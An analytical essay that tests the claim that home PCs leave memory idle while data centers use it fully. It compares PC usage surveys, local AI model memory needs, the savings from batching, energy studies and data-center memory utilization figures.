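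Suppose the owner of a 32-gigabyte PC uses it five hours a day with the memory half full, and runs a local model for 1.2 of those hours. The PC is in use for 5 of 24 hours, or 21% of the day. Its memory use is 16 × 5 = 80 gigabyte-hours out of a possible 768, or 10%. It runs the model for 1.2 of 24 hours, or 5% of the day.

Gigabyte-hours are the best measure for an argument about scarce memory, because factories can't make enough gigabytes. Measuring only hours of use counts a PC's memory as fully used even when 28 of its 32 gigabytes are empty. But hours of use are much easier to measure, and most of the evidence is about them.

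### Hours at the PC

*Energy Consumption of Consumer Electronics in U.S. Homes in 2024*, a study by Urban and Roth that a trade association of electronics companies commissioned, provides the most useful recent estimates of how long Americans use their computers. The main survey, in November 2024, covered a representative sample of 2,043 households. Urban and Roth asked people about their use the day before, because people remember yesterday better than they can describe a typical week.

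Researchers found that people actively use the average desktop for 1,445 hours a year, or about four hours a day, and the average portable computer for 1,242 hours. Those are 16% and 14% of the year, about three times Altman's figure. Games consoles, which also have memory, are used only slightly less.

The table also includes older figures. Fraunhofer USA (2022), the research organization where Urban and Roth work, reported the 2017 and 2020 figures from earlier studies in the same series. The 2012 figures come from *Computer usage and national energy consumption* (Desroches, Fuchs and colleagues, 2014), which metered the electricity use of 64 home computers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

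| Year | Machines | What the hours include | Hours a day | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US home desktops | Active use, from a survey | 4.0 | 16% |
| 2024 | US home portables | Active use, from a survey | 3.4 | 14% |
| 2024 | US games consoles | Active use, from a survey | 3.2 | 13% |
| 2020 | US home desktop towers | Use during the pandemic | 5.7 | 24% |
| 2017 | US home desktop towers | Use | 5.2 | 22% |
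| 2012 | 45 Bay Area desktops | All time switched on, from meters | 7.3 (median 4.2) | 30% (median 18%) |
| 2012 | 11 Bay Area laptops | All time switched on, from meters | 4.8 (median 2.1) | 20% (median 9%) |

None of these averages is near 5%, but use varies a lot between computers. A few of the metered computers ran almost around the clock and raised the average, while half of the desktops were on for 4.2 hours a day or less, including any time when nobody was there. The typical PC is therefore probably less busy than the average, and some PCs must be below 5%. The median for laptops is lower still, but it comes from only 11 machines, and Desroches and colleagues did not measure any charging at other outlets.

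Unused computers could lower the average too. Writing for GamesRadar+, Robertson guessed that Altman had old and inactive machines in mind, but Urban and Roth counted only devices that people had plugged in during the past month. They estimated that there were 69 million such desktops and 116 million such portables, which people use about 15% of the time on average. Lowering the average to 5% would require two unused computers for every one in use, or about 370 million machines. That is nearly three per American home, and although many families have an old laptop, few are likely to have that many unused computers.

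Even the computers people use are idle some of the time, partly because households own more of them than they can use at once. Based on the survey's figures, there are about one and a half computers per home, plus three consoles for every four homes. When someone moves from a desktop to a laptop, the desktop's memory sits idle, and the laptop can't use it.

If home memory is in use 16% of the time, Altman's comparison favors data centers less than he suggested. The memory would do more good at home if an hour of use there were worth more than about six hours of AI work in a data center that is always busy, rather than more than twenty.

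### What happens when nobody is using the PC

A PC's memory often stays full when nobody is using the machine. Urban and Roth estimate that the average desktop spends 53% of the year switched on but idle, 14% asleep and 17% off. Each state affects the memory differently.

While a PC is idle, its programs and documents stay in memory, and the processor does little except background jobs such as backups and updates. In sleep mode, the PC cuts power to most of its parts but keeps refreshing the DRAM to preserve its contents. The average desktop draws 2.2 watts asleep, compared with 51 in active use. In hibernation, the PC copies the contents of its memory to the drive and switches off, then copies them back when it is turned on again. After an ordinary shutdown, the memory is empty and the PC has to load programs from the drive again.

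A desktop's memory holds data for 83% of the year, counting active use, idling and sleep. If it is half full throughout that time, data occupy 42% of its gigabyte-hours, more than eight times Altman's figure. But that number overstates how useful the memory is. A browser tab that sits in memory all night saves its owner a few seconds in the morning, and the drive could hold the same data almost as well. It makes more sense to count only the hours when someone is using the PC or has left it working on something. The same rule has to apply to data centers, since servers can also hold data that nobody is using.

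The idle hours are also the least certain part of the survey. People can say fairly well how long they used a computer yesterday, but they may not know what it did afterward. Urban and Roth therefore asked people who were the first to use a computer that day to recall what state they found it in. Only 33% of desktops apparently went to sleep, hibernated or switched off after use, down from 62% in 2020. Urban and Roth say it is unclear how reliable that change is. They estimate that the average desktop is on for almost 17 hours a day, more than twice as long as the desktops metered in 2012. Habits may have changed in twelve years, but a gap that large is a good reason to meter desktops again.

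### How full the memory is

Less is known about how many gigabytes people fill. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, surveys its users' hardware every month. In November 2026, 41.39% of the PCs in the survey had 16 gigabytes of memory and 37.38% had 32, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). AOinform's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026) gives nearly the same figures. These are gaming PCs, and ordinary family computers probably have less memory.

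The monthly changes in Steam's hardware survey are too erratic to show what people are buying. TweakTown's *Steam gamers finally catching on to the need for 32GB RAM* predicted that 32 gigabytes could become the most common size as soon as March 2026. That month, its share dropped by 20.31%, which *PC RAM prices are so high* (2026) attributed to gamers settling for cheaper PCs or perhaps selling their memory. In September, 32 gigabytes took the lead, but Hunt (2026), in *Steam's September hardware survey has 32GB RAM beating 16GB despite sky-high prices*, doubted that everyone had suddenly bought more. The share fell by over five points in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops*.

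A likelier explanation is that the mix of people answering the survey changes from month to month. Lilly (2026), in *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal*, attributed a similar sudden change in October's graphics-card figures to shifting regional participation. The survey is still good evidence that most gaming PCs have either 16 or 32 gigabytes.

It doesn't show how much of that memory programs fill, and the hardware press mostly recommends a size without measuring typical use. Still, we can use the survey of PC hours to work out how full the memory would have to be for Altman's figure to be right. If people use the average desktop 16% of the time, its memory would have to be about 30% full during those hours for 5% of its gigabyte-hours to be used. That is about 5 gigabytes out of 16, or 10 out of 32.

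On a 16-gigabyte PC, 5 gigabytes is a light load. Windows and its background programs can take up most of those 5 gigabytes before the owner opens a browser. On a 32-gigabyte PC, 10 gigabytes is ordinary for browsing, email and documents. With its memory half full, the average desktop would use 8% of its gigabyte-hours and the average portable 7%. By this measure, 5% is a little low for many people but not absurd.

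These estimates count only the memory that programs request. The operating system also uses spare memory to keep copies of files it has recently read from the drive. Fetching data from DRAM takes about a ten-millionth of a second, while even a fast solid-state drive takes hundreds of times as long, so a game or photo library opens faster the second time. If a program needs the space, the system discards the copies at once, because the originals are still on the drive. Windows therefore counts this memory as "available" even though it holds data. A 16-gigabyte PC might have 8 gigabytes used by programs, 6 holding copies of files and 2 empty.

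How much the cache should count is debatable, because the first few gigabytes may save a lot of waiting, but the last few often hold files that nobody will open again before they are discarded. Even if the cache filled all the spare memory and all of it counted, the average desktop's memory use would rise only from 8% to 16% of gigabyte-hours, because the desktop is in use for only 16% of hours.

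### Buying enough for the busiest hour

People buy memory for their most demanding use rather than their average use. *PC RAM prices are so high* recommends 32 gigabytes for gaming because many players stream or record a game while a browser, a video editor and other programs are open, and 16 gigabytes may not be enough to run them all at once. With too little memory, the game stutters, even if much of that memory is unused at other times of day.

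Suppose someone with a 32-gigabyte PC browses for three hours a day, filling 8 gigabytes of memory, and plays a game for two hours, filling 20. They use the PC 21% of the time but fill only 64 of its 768 daily gigabyte-hours of memory, or 8%. The first 16 gigabytes, which the owner needs most, are 15% used. The other 16 are needed only during the game, which fills 4 of them, so they are 2% used.

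Those extra gigabytes matter most to Altman's argument, because a shortage usually makes people buy less memory, such as 16 gigabytes instead of 32, rather than none. They give up the part they would have used least, but they would miss it when they most wanted it, and a daily average doesn't show that.

The way manufacturers sell memory makes average use look even lower. Memory comes in a few sizes, so someone who needs 18 gigabytes may have to buy 32. Buyers of thin laptops usually can't add memory later, so a careful buyer pays for what programs may need in four or five years.

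### Hours running a model

Altman was talking about people who want to run AI at home, so model hours may be what he meant. They are also the hardest to check, because nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how long people run local models. Urban and Roth listed AI on home devices as needing more study, but they were interested in its electricity use, and found it too early to say whether that would be significant.

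To run a local model for 5% of the day, the average desktop user would have to run it for 30% of their time at the PC, and the average laptop user for 35%. That is a lot for someone who asks a chatbot the occasional question. Most households presumably run one for close to 0% of the day, since few people run local models at all.

Many home PCs couldn't run a good AI model. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, the open-weight model that Raffel praised, doesn't fit in the main memory of a 16-gigabyte PC even when compressed. Graphics cards have their own fast memory, but only 2.32% of the PCs in Steam's November survey have a card with 24 gigabytes, according to HardverFokusz.hu. The most common size is 8 gigabytes.

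For people who do run models, the share of the day that memory is in use depends on whether the time a model stays loaded after its reply is counted. Answering twenty questions a day, at half a minute each, takes the model ten minutes, or 0.7% of the day. But loading a large model from the drive is slow, so the software may keep it in memory in case of another question. If it does so for five minutes after each reply, and no new question arrives in that time, the model occupies memory for 110 minutes, or 8% of the day.

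Programs that work unattended could use home PCs during some of the long idle hours recorded in the electricity survey. An AI agent, for example, can write code or sort through documents at night, when the owner doesn't need the PC.

### Who fits the 5% figure

The next table applies all three measures to invented but realistic users. The hours of use include time when the owner has left a model running.

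| User | Memory and daily use | Hours of use | Gigabyte-hours | Model hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light laptop user | 16 GB; one hour with 6 GB full | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Evening gamer | 32 GB; three hours of browsing and two of gaming, as above | 21% | 8% | 0% |
| Home worker | 32 GB; nine hours with 16 GB full | 38% | 19% | 0% |
| Local AI hobbyist | 64 GB; five hours with 16 GB full, and a 20 GB model as well for 1.2 of them | 21% | 7% | 5% |
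| Overnight AI user | 64 GB; five hours with 16 GB full, then a 20 GB model for eight hours | 54% | 16% | 33% |

Altman's figure of 5% is too low for the time people spend using their PCs. It fits someone who uses a laptop for an hour in the evening, but the American average is about three times that figure, and a gamer or home worker can easily reach four to eight times it. His figure is much closer when use is measured in gigabyte-hours. Light users fall below it and gamers and hobbyists are only slightly above it, although it is still far too low for people who work at home all day.

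The figure fits best for memory that someone buys specially to run AI, which is the memory that matters most to Altman's argument. The hobbyist in the table needs 36 gigabytes when the model is running and only 16 the rest of the time. A 32-gigabyte PC would be slightly too small, so they buy one with 64. They need the second 32 gigabytes for 1.2 hours a day, or 5% of the time, and then use only 4 of them. Averaged over the day, less than 1% of that extra memory is in use. A bigger model would fill more of it, and a model that ran through the night would use it for several times as long.

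## How much more AI work shared memory does

A home PC wastes capacity when it sits idle, but it also uses its hardware poorly while running a model, because it has to read billions of weights from memory to produce one token for one person. A server can use the same read to produce a token for each of dozens or hundreds of people. Altman mentioned only the saving from less idle time, but this one can be larger. It shrinks as conversations get longer, and it doesn't matter when a model fits in memory the owner already has.

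### The speed limit for one user

A language model handles a request in two stages. It processes the whole prompt at once, then writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token the processor has to fetch weights from memory again, because the small, fast store inside the processor can hold only a tiny part of them. One user's speed therefore has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

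Bandwidth is the amount of data memory can deliver each second. Two sticks of DDR5-6000, a common choice for a fast desktop PC, deliver at most 96 gigabytes a second. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led comparison of local and cloud AI, lists 546 gigabytes a second for Apple's Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max chip and 8,000 for Nvidia's B200 data center processor.

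The number of bytes read per token depends on the model. Nanbeige4.3-33B is small enough to run on a laptop, according to *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It is a "dense" model, which uses all 33 billion of its weights for every token, so at half a byte per weight it reads 16.5 gigabytes each time. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, the model Raffel praised, is a "mixture of experts", which divides its weights into many blocks, called experts, and passes each token through only a few. It holds 35 billion weights in memory but reads only about 3 billion, or 1.5 gigabytes, per token.

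| Machine | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling for the dense model (tokens/s) | Ceiling for the mixture of experts (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop PC, two sticks of DDR5-6000 | 96 | 6 | 64 |
| Mac Studio, M4 Max | 546 | 33 | 364 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,000 | 485 | 5,333 |

Real speeds are lower, since the processor also has to read the KV cache and no memory system reaches its full rated speed. At thousands of tokens a second, other delays become the main limit on speed.

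Six tokens a second is about as fast as most people read, which is fine for a short answer. But many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Nanbeige's model produced 158,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' main set of tests. At the ceiling, each task would take seven and a half hours on the DDR5 desktop and 80 minutes on the Mac. Few gaming PCs have a graphics card with enough memory to hold this model.

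### What batching adds

A processor that serves one user spends most of its time waiting for memory. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Nvidia's H100, an older data-center processor, can fetch about 1.7 trillion two-byte weights a second, enough for about 3.4 trillion operations. It can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so serving one user uses about a third of one percent of its arithmetic capacity.

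Batching uses some of the processor's idle computing capacity. The processor fetches a weight once and applies it to the latest token of every user in the batch before it fetches the next weight. With 64 users, one read of a dense model's weights produces 64 tokens instead of one.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the effect of batching on a B200 processor running Qwen3-8B, a small dense model. When they increased the batch from one query to 64, the processor's power draw rose from 255 to 883 watts, but the energy per answer fell from 6,449 joules to 548. Those figures imply that the same processor and memory produced about 41 times as many answers per second.

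Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published for a much bigger system, covering 24 hours in February 2025. Each server generating answers had eight H800 processors and produced about 14,800 tokens a second. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so one server was handling about 700 conversations at once.

DeepSeek's figures also show that each conversation needed little memory. The company's totals for the day, 608 billion tokens read and 168 billion written, would keep about 95 servers busy with prompts and 131 with answers. With 640 gigabytes of HBM in each server, that comes to about 1.6 gigabytes for every conversation in progress. The model has 671 billion weights, so someone running it at home would need 671 gigabytes at DeepSeek's one byte per weight, or about 336 if the weights were rounded to half a byte each.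 Even the smaller figure is more than 200 times the memory per conversation on DeepSeek's servers. This estimate leaves out the servers' ordinary DRAM and the caches on disk that saved DeepSeek from reprocessing 56% of its input tokens.

A mixture-of-experts model needs many simultaneous users for batching to work well. DeepSeek's model has 256 experts in most of its layers and routes each token to eight of them. In a batch of 64 users, each expert handles only two tokens on average, so the processor reads most of the weights but reuses each one very little. Giving each expert an average of 64 tokens takes about 2,000 users. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes the solution, which is to spread the experts over many processors and send each token to the processors that hold its experts. Adding servers to such a system raises the output of each server as well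 as the total.

That gives large AI companies an advantage that a small office server can't match. At home, the same design gives a single user fast answers, because generating each token requires reading few of the weights, but the computer still has to keep all the experts in memory.

### Where batching stops helping

Users can share weights but not KV caches. Suppose the weights take up *W* gigabytes, each cache takes up *K*, and *b* people use the model at once. On separate machines they need *b* × (*W* + *K*) gigabytes. On a shared server they need *W* + *b* × *K*. Sharing therefore reduces the memory they need by a factor of

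*b*(*W* + *K*) ÷ (*W* + *bK*)

This factor can't exceed 1 + *W*/*K*, however many people join. The most that sharing can save is a factor of 31 if the weights are thirty times as large as a cache, and a factor of two if they are the same size. For a dense model, the same formula gives the saving in data read per token.

Long conversations can bring the limit close to one. *PackKV* (2025), a paper on compressing the cache, gives the example of CodeLlama-2-7B, an older programming model. Its weights take up 14 gigabytes, but a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 50 gigabytes of cache. By the formula, sharing could save at most about 22% of the memory. Newer models usually store much less per token, so this is close to a worst case.

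Large caches also limit how many people a processor can serve at once. In an example from *FlashAccel* (2026), a conversation of about 8,000 tokens needs 2 gigabytes of cache, and the processor has room for only eight such conversations. *RetroInfer* (2025) reports that an 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 running a model with 8 billion weights can hold at most four conversations of 128,000 tokens. Adding the fourth produced hardly any more tokens per second, because reading the caches already took up all the bandwidth.

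In theory, a large enough batch would be limited by arithmetic instead of memory bandwidth. The H100 reaches that point at about 300 users if it reads only two-byte weights, but having to read the caches as well usually prevents this. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that an H100 writing answers with Llama-3-70B is between 6 and more than 200 times short of that point. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that reading the caches stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size, since each user's cache serves only that user. The effect in practice is less certain. According to *SLIM* (2026), several studies suggest that the caches become the main bottleneck in large batches, but researchers have paid little attention to batches of that size.

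Batching adds little throughput for long prompts, because the processor can work on thousands of tokens from one prompt together. Even one user can therefore keep its arithmetic units busy.

Batching also makes each user wait longer, so a provider that promises instant answers gives up much of the advantage of sharing. *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, shows how much faster answers add to the cost. On H100s, a million tokens cost about $1.20 with about 605 users at once, but $13.92 when each user got a much faster response and the processors could serve only about eight people. On Nvidia's newer GB300 system, the cost rose from 8 cents with about 3,186 users to 29 cents with 577. In another SemiAnalysis test, the H100's cost rose from 44 cents with about 132 users to $2.11 with 17.

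### A worked comparison

This example combines the two savings, and all its numbers are assumptions. A model has 60 gigabytes of weights, about the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at half a byte per weight, and each user needs 2 gigabytes of KV cache.

At home, one person needs 62 gigabytes of memory and uses the model for 1.2 hours a day, which is Altman's figure of 5% of the day. The memory stays in the PC all day, so each hour of use takes 62 × 24 ÷ 1.2 = 1,240 gigabyte-hours.

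A server with 64 users holds one copy of the weights and 64 caches, or 60 + 64 × 2 = 188 gigabytes. That is about 2.94 gigabytes per user. If the server is busy 60% of the time, each hour of use takes 2.94 ÷ 0.6, or about 4.9 gigabyte-hours. The 60% is a guess, and the real figure may be quite different.

The home user therefore takes up about 250 times as much memory for an hour of AI as the data center user. A factor of 12 comes from less idling, since data center memory is in use 60% of the time and home memory 5%. Altman's argument about idle memory covers only this factor. The remaining factor of 21 comes from sharing the model's weights among users.

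If the cache grows to 40 gigabytes, as it might when an AI agent works through a long task, the home user needs 100 gigabytes, and each hour of use takes 2,000 gigabyte-hours of memory. The server needs 2,620 gigabytes, and each hour of use takes about 68 gigabyte-hours. The ratio falls to about 29 because sharing the weights now saves only a factor of 2.4, while less idling still saves a factor of 12.

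An hour of use can also produce more work on the server than on a home computer. If the model is dense and the cache is small, a Mac Studio could write at most 9 tokens a second. The server's 188 gigabytes would just fit in one B200, which could write up to 43 tokens a second for each of the 64 users. Measured in tokens instead of hours, the ratio would be about five times as large.

### Counting only the memory that AI adds

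The illustration counts all 62 gigabytes as memory used for local AI. That is fair for a computer that someone buys to run the model, but people don't buy most home memory for AI. If a model fits in the memory that the owner's other programs leave free, the owner can run it without buying more. A 32-gigabyte PC with 10 gigabytes in use has room for Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and a few gigabytes of cache.

In that case the comparison favors the home user, who takes no memory from anyone. Each request they answer at home frees a little memory on a server, so Altman should want people to do this while memory is scarce.

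The comparison changes when someone buys extra memory to run AI. The local AI hobbyist described earlier needs 64 gigabytes instead of 32 to run a 20-gigabyte model for 1.2 hours a day. The extra 32 gigabytes take up 640 gigabyte-hours per hour of use. If 18 of the model's 20 gigabytes are weights and 2 are cache, a server with 64 users could provide the same model with about 3.8 gigabyte-hours per hour of use.

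But cloud users often choose a far larger model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. At half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. With 64 users and small caches, an hour with a model this size uses about 40 gigabyte-hours of memory, ten times as much as an hour with the small model on a server. With 700 users it would use about 7 gigabyte-hours, so the biggest models depend most on having many users.

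The server may also have to keep caches for people who aren't waiting for an answer. When someone pauses to read, the provider can either keep their cache or delete it and recompute it later. *FlashAccel* cites an estimate that reusing most caches may take up to four times as much cache memory.

The table shows how these changes affect the result. Except where a row lists a different value, the home user runs the model for 1.2 hours a day, and the server has 64 users and is busy 60% of the time.

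| Assumption | Home (GB-hours per hour of use) | Server (GB-hours per hour of use) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 GB of weights, 2 GB cache | 1,240 | 4.9 | 250 |
| The server keeps four times as much cache | 1,240 | 15 | 83 |
| 40 GB cache | 2,000 | 68 | 29 |
| 2 GB cache, home model runs eight hours a day | 186 | 4.9 | 38 |
| 40 GB cache, home model runs eight hours a day | 300 | 68 | 4.4 |
| 20 GB model at home in 32 GB of added memory, same model on the server | 640 | 3.8 | 170 |
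| 20 GB model at home in 32 GB of added memory, 1,400 GB of weights on the server | 640 | 40 | 16 |
| 20 GB model at home in spare memory | 0 | 3.8 | Home needs less |

Among people who buy memory for AI, local use is easiest to justify for those whose agents work through long tasks every night. For them, the server's advantage is only about four to one, and it would be smaller if the table included the extra wafer area that a gigabyte of HBM needs. For those who ask only a few questions a day, the server's advantage is so large that no reasonable change to the assumptions would reverse it.

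### Energy and money

Researchers have mostly compared local and cloud AI by energy or price rather than by memory. Their results are still relevant because batching saves energy for the same reason that it saves memory. However, the results depend heavily on which energy use or costs each study attributes to the local machine.

When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models one request at a time, a B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as an M4 Max. They acknowledge that this understates the difference in practice, because a data center wouldn't run a B200 for one person. Combining their results for a B200 handling 64 requests at once with those for the Mac gives about 28 times as many correct answers per joule for Qwen3-8B and 31 times as many for gpt-oss-120b. These figures cover only the power the AI processors draw, not cooling or the rest of the server.

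Other studies find smaller gaps. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) tested how well AI models build and discuss diagrams of cause and effect, comparing cloud models with large open-weight models on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory. The Mac used 5.9 to 10.3 watt-hours per query, roughly 3.7 to 6.4 times the cloud's figure of about 1.6, which is an estimate from earlier research. The local models also passed fewer tests (53–76%, against 83–89% for the cloud models), so they used 7.8 to 17.3 watt-hours per correct answer, compared with 1.8 or 1.9 for the cloud models.

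Failures matter even more for agents, which can work for a long time and produce nothing useful. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) points out that on hard tasks, failed runs can cost more than successful ones. A low price per token may not save money if the model needs several attempts.

*The Battery Price of edge AI* (2026) tested small models on a Pixel 8, an iPhone 14 and a server with an A100. The phones used about three times as much energy per token as the server did when it processed requests in batches. When the study included pollution from making the devices, the phones' environmental impact was five to seven times the server's, and manufacturing accounted for 84–87% of the phones' impact. But most people would own a phone anyway, so if running a model doesn't make them replace it sooner, the threefold difference in energy is the better comparison.

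*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that local systems use 5 to 10 times less energy per query than the cloud. Its arithmetic doesn't support this. It divides a local server's energy among ten users, but after working out each of 32 users' share of a cloud processor's energy, it multiplies that share by 32. Calculated the same way, the two figures are 0.078 and 0.103, a difference of about a quarter. The paper's energy figures are also a thousand times too low, because the power and times in its table give watt-hours, not the milliwatt-hours it reports.

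Local AI can look much cheaper than cloud AI if the price of the hardware is left out. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) used a small model on a laptop's graphics card to interpret sensor readings. Electricity for a thousand readings cost about 0.06 cents, while the cheapest cloud model tested cost 8.6 cents, or 134 times as much. The local model was right 97.4% of the time indoors and 92.9% outdoors, and the best cloud models did slightly better.

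That comparison is right for a laptop that would otherwise sit idle. For someone who has to buy hardware, whether the purchase pays off depends on how much they use it. At 100,000 readings a day, the cheapest cloud model would cost $8.60 a day, so avoiding that charge would pay for a $485 memory kit in about eight weeks. At twenty readings a day, it would save about 63 cents a year. An ordinary chat costs more than a sensor reading, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

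Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a mixed system that handled 80.2 million queries in a day. Software sent easier queries to small models on Macs and the rest to a large model in a data center, which served 16 people at a time. The system used 80% less energy than sending everything to the large model when the software sorted every query correctly, and 64% less when it sorted 80% of them correctly.

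The researchers explain that most of this energy saving comes from using smaller models. Those models would use even less energy on shared servers. The simulation gives good reason to avoid sending easy questions to the biggest model, but much less reason to buy memory to answer them at home.

### How good the home models are

*Intelligence per Watt* also tests how much of the cloud's work home models could do. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran about a million questions through more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token. Half the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, nearly all the rest from a set of reasoning problems, and the remainder from two smaller sets of exam questions. An AI judge marked the open-ended answers, and a local model passed if it did at least as well as Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model.

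At least one local model succeeded on 88.7% of the questions, but that figure assumes the user always picks a model that will get the answer right. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3%, and it needs a computer like the 128-gigabyte Mac used in the tests. Qwen3-14B, which fits easily in an ordinary PC, succeeded on about 60%. Local models had improved quickly. The best one of 2023 succeeded on only 23.2%.

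The local models did much better at conversation than at difficult reasoning. The best of them handled 88.9% of the chat questions but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems, and local models made almost no progress on the hardest of those. The main test left out long conversations and agents. In a small extra test of 245 agent tasks, one large open-weight model did nearly as well on a Mac as on a server with eight H100s, but took more than ten times as long.

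The best open-weight models have come close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared their scores on an Artificial Analysis index designed to track progress over time. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, close to Mozilla's estimate.

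Those gaps don't apply to home PCs, which have too little memory for the models involved. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 550 gigabytes at half a byte each, and Kimi K3 needs about two and a half times as much. A better guide is Epoch AI's analysis of models that fit on a top gaming graphics card. In 2025, these models matched the best AI of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the real gap may have been longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests.

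The latest small models still have obvious weaknesses. Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B both score 20 on the current version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. They solved 11% and 15% of the problems, respectively, on its hard programming test. On its test of factual knowledge, they answered 12% and 17% of the questions correctly, and Nanbeige's model declined to answer 71%. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on an older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, but the company has since changed the tests, so the two scores aren't comparable.

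Both of those models are dense, so they run slowly in ordinary PC memory. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B suits a home PC much better because it would take up about 7.5 gigabytes and uses fewer than 3 billion weights per token, so a PC with two sticks of DDR5 could run it at up to 69 tokens a second. But it scores only 11, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model…* (2026). A model with 36 billion weights that uses about 4 billion at a time scores 14. For now, an owner who doesn't want to buy more hardware has to choose between a fast model and a better one, and neither comes close to the models the same person can use in a data center.

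## How fully data centers use their memory

Altman contrasted idle memory at home with "maximum utilization in the cloud", but he gave no figure for the cloud. Published utilization figures for AI processors range from 5% in one large sample of company clusters to about 80% at a big public service, partly because people count different things as use.

### Four meanings of "in use"

Memory in a data center can be in use in any of these senses:

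- Allocated: a customer has rented it or a program has reserved it, so nobody else can have it.
- Filled: it holds data.
- Read: programs often fetch or change the data in it.
- Working: the processor that reads it is busy.

Suppose a company rents an AI processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, loads a 60-gigabyte model and sends it requests for one hour a day. The company has allocated all of the memory and filled 75% of it, but the processor reads the memory only 4% of the time.

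*The Model Parking Tax* (2026), a study of the electricity that idle models use, recorded an extreme case. It monitored 14 Nvidia H100 processors every 30 seconds for 18 days. Programs held up to 77 of a processor's 80 gigabytes of memory, yet the processors were busy 0.11% of the time on average. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a processor's memory can be nearly full while the processor is almost idle.

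Programs that serve language models also make memory look fuller than it is. They set aside a large pool for KV caches when they start (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025, *Prism*), so a monitoring tool may report that the memory is nearly full before anyone has sent a request.

Even a busy processor may be doing little. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) warns that the percentage engineers often quote doesn't directly measure useful matrix multiplication, the main work of a language model. (GPUs are the graphics processors on which most AI runs.)

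### Ordinary servers

The most detailed measurements of wasted memory in ordinary cloud servers come from Microsoft's *Pond* paper (Li, Berger and colleagues, 2022), which studied 100 clusters of its Azure cloud over 75 days. Azure customers rent virtual machines, each of which needs a share of a server's processor cores and memory. Once customers have taken all the cores, Microsoft can't rent out any leftover memory, which engineers call stranded memory.

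The share of memory that is stranded rises as customers rent more of a cluster's cores. In clusters with 75% of cores rented, 6% of the memory was stranded. At about 85%, it was over 10%, and in the worst cases during busy periods it passed 25%.

Customers also rent more memory than they usually need, much as PC owners buy enough for their busiest hour. About half of the virtual machines touched less than half of their memory. If 10% of a server's memory is stranded and customers touch half of the rest, only 45% is used. Even that overstates use, because it counts memory that a program touched once and never needed again. These figures predate the AI boom.

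A more recent figure is lower. *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization* (Gil, 2026) reports measurements from tens of thousands of clusters that run Kubernetes, software that spreads programs over many servers. On average, the clusters used 20% of their memory in 2025, down from 23% a year earlier, and 8% of their ordinary processor capacity. Gil's company, Cast AI, sells software that raises these percentages. It describes the sampled clusters as "non-optimized", so the sample probably leaves out many of the better-run ones.

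The server figures count all data in memory, whether or not anyone needs it, so the fairest comparison is with the 42% for a half-full home desktop, which counts all the time its memory holds data. By that measure, memory in Microsoft's servers was about as full as a home desktop's, and memory in Cast AI's sample was half as full. A server may do more useful work overnight than an idle PC, but these measurements don't show how much more.

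### Memory on AI processors

In *Harvest*, Gopal and Kaffes (2026) collected figures for the memory attached to AI processors. The second row of the table comes from *FlexPipe* (2025), which studied two weeks of data from a major cloud provider.

| Cluster | Work | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 2020 | Training and inference on 6,500 GPUs | 20% or less on 68% of machines, 50% or less on 87% |
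| A major cloud provider | Inference only | Average 43%, median 29% |
| ByteDance | Production work | 42%, rising to 48% when programs shared GPUs |
| Kalos | Developing language models | Over 75% on half of the GPUs |

Gopal and Kaffes designed a system that lends one processor's spare memory to its neighbors, so they had reason to look for clusters with a lot of unused memory. But they also included Kalos, a cluster where memory was much fuller. Large language models fill much more of the available memory than most earlier AI programs did. Alibaba's 2020 figures predate ChatGPT, so they aren't a good guide to memory use in a modern chatbot service.

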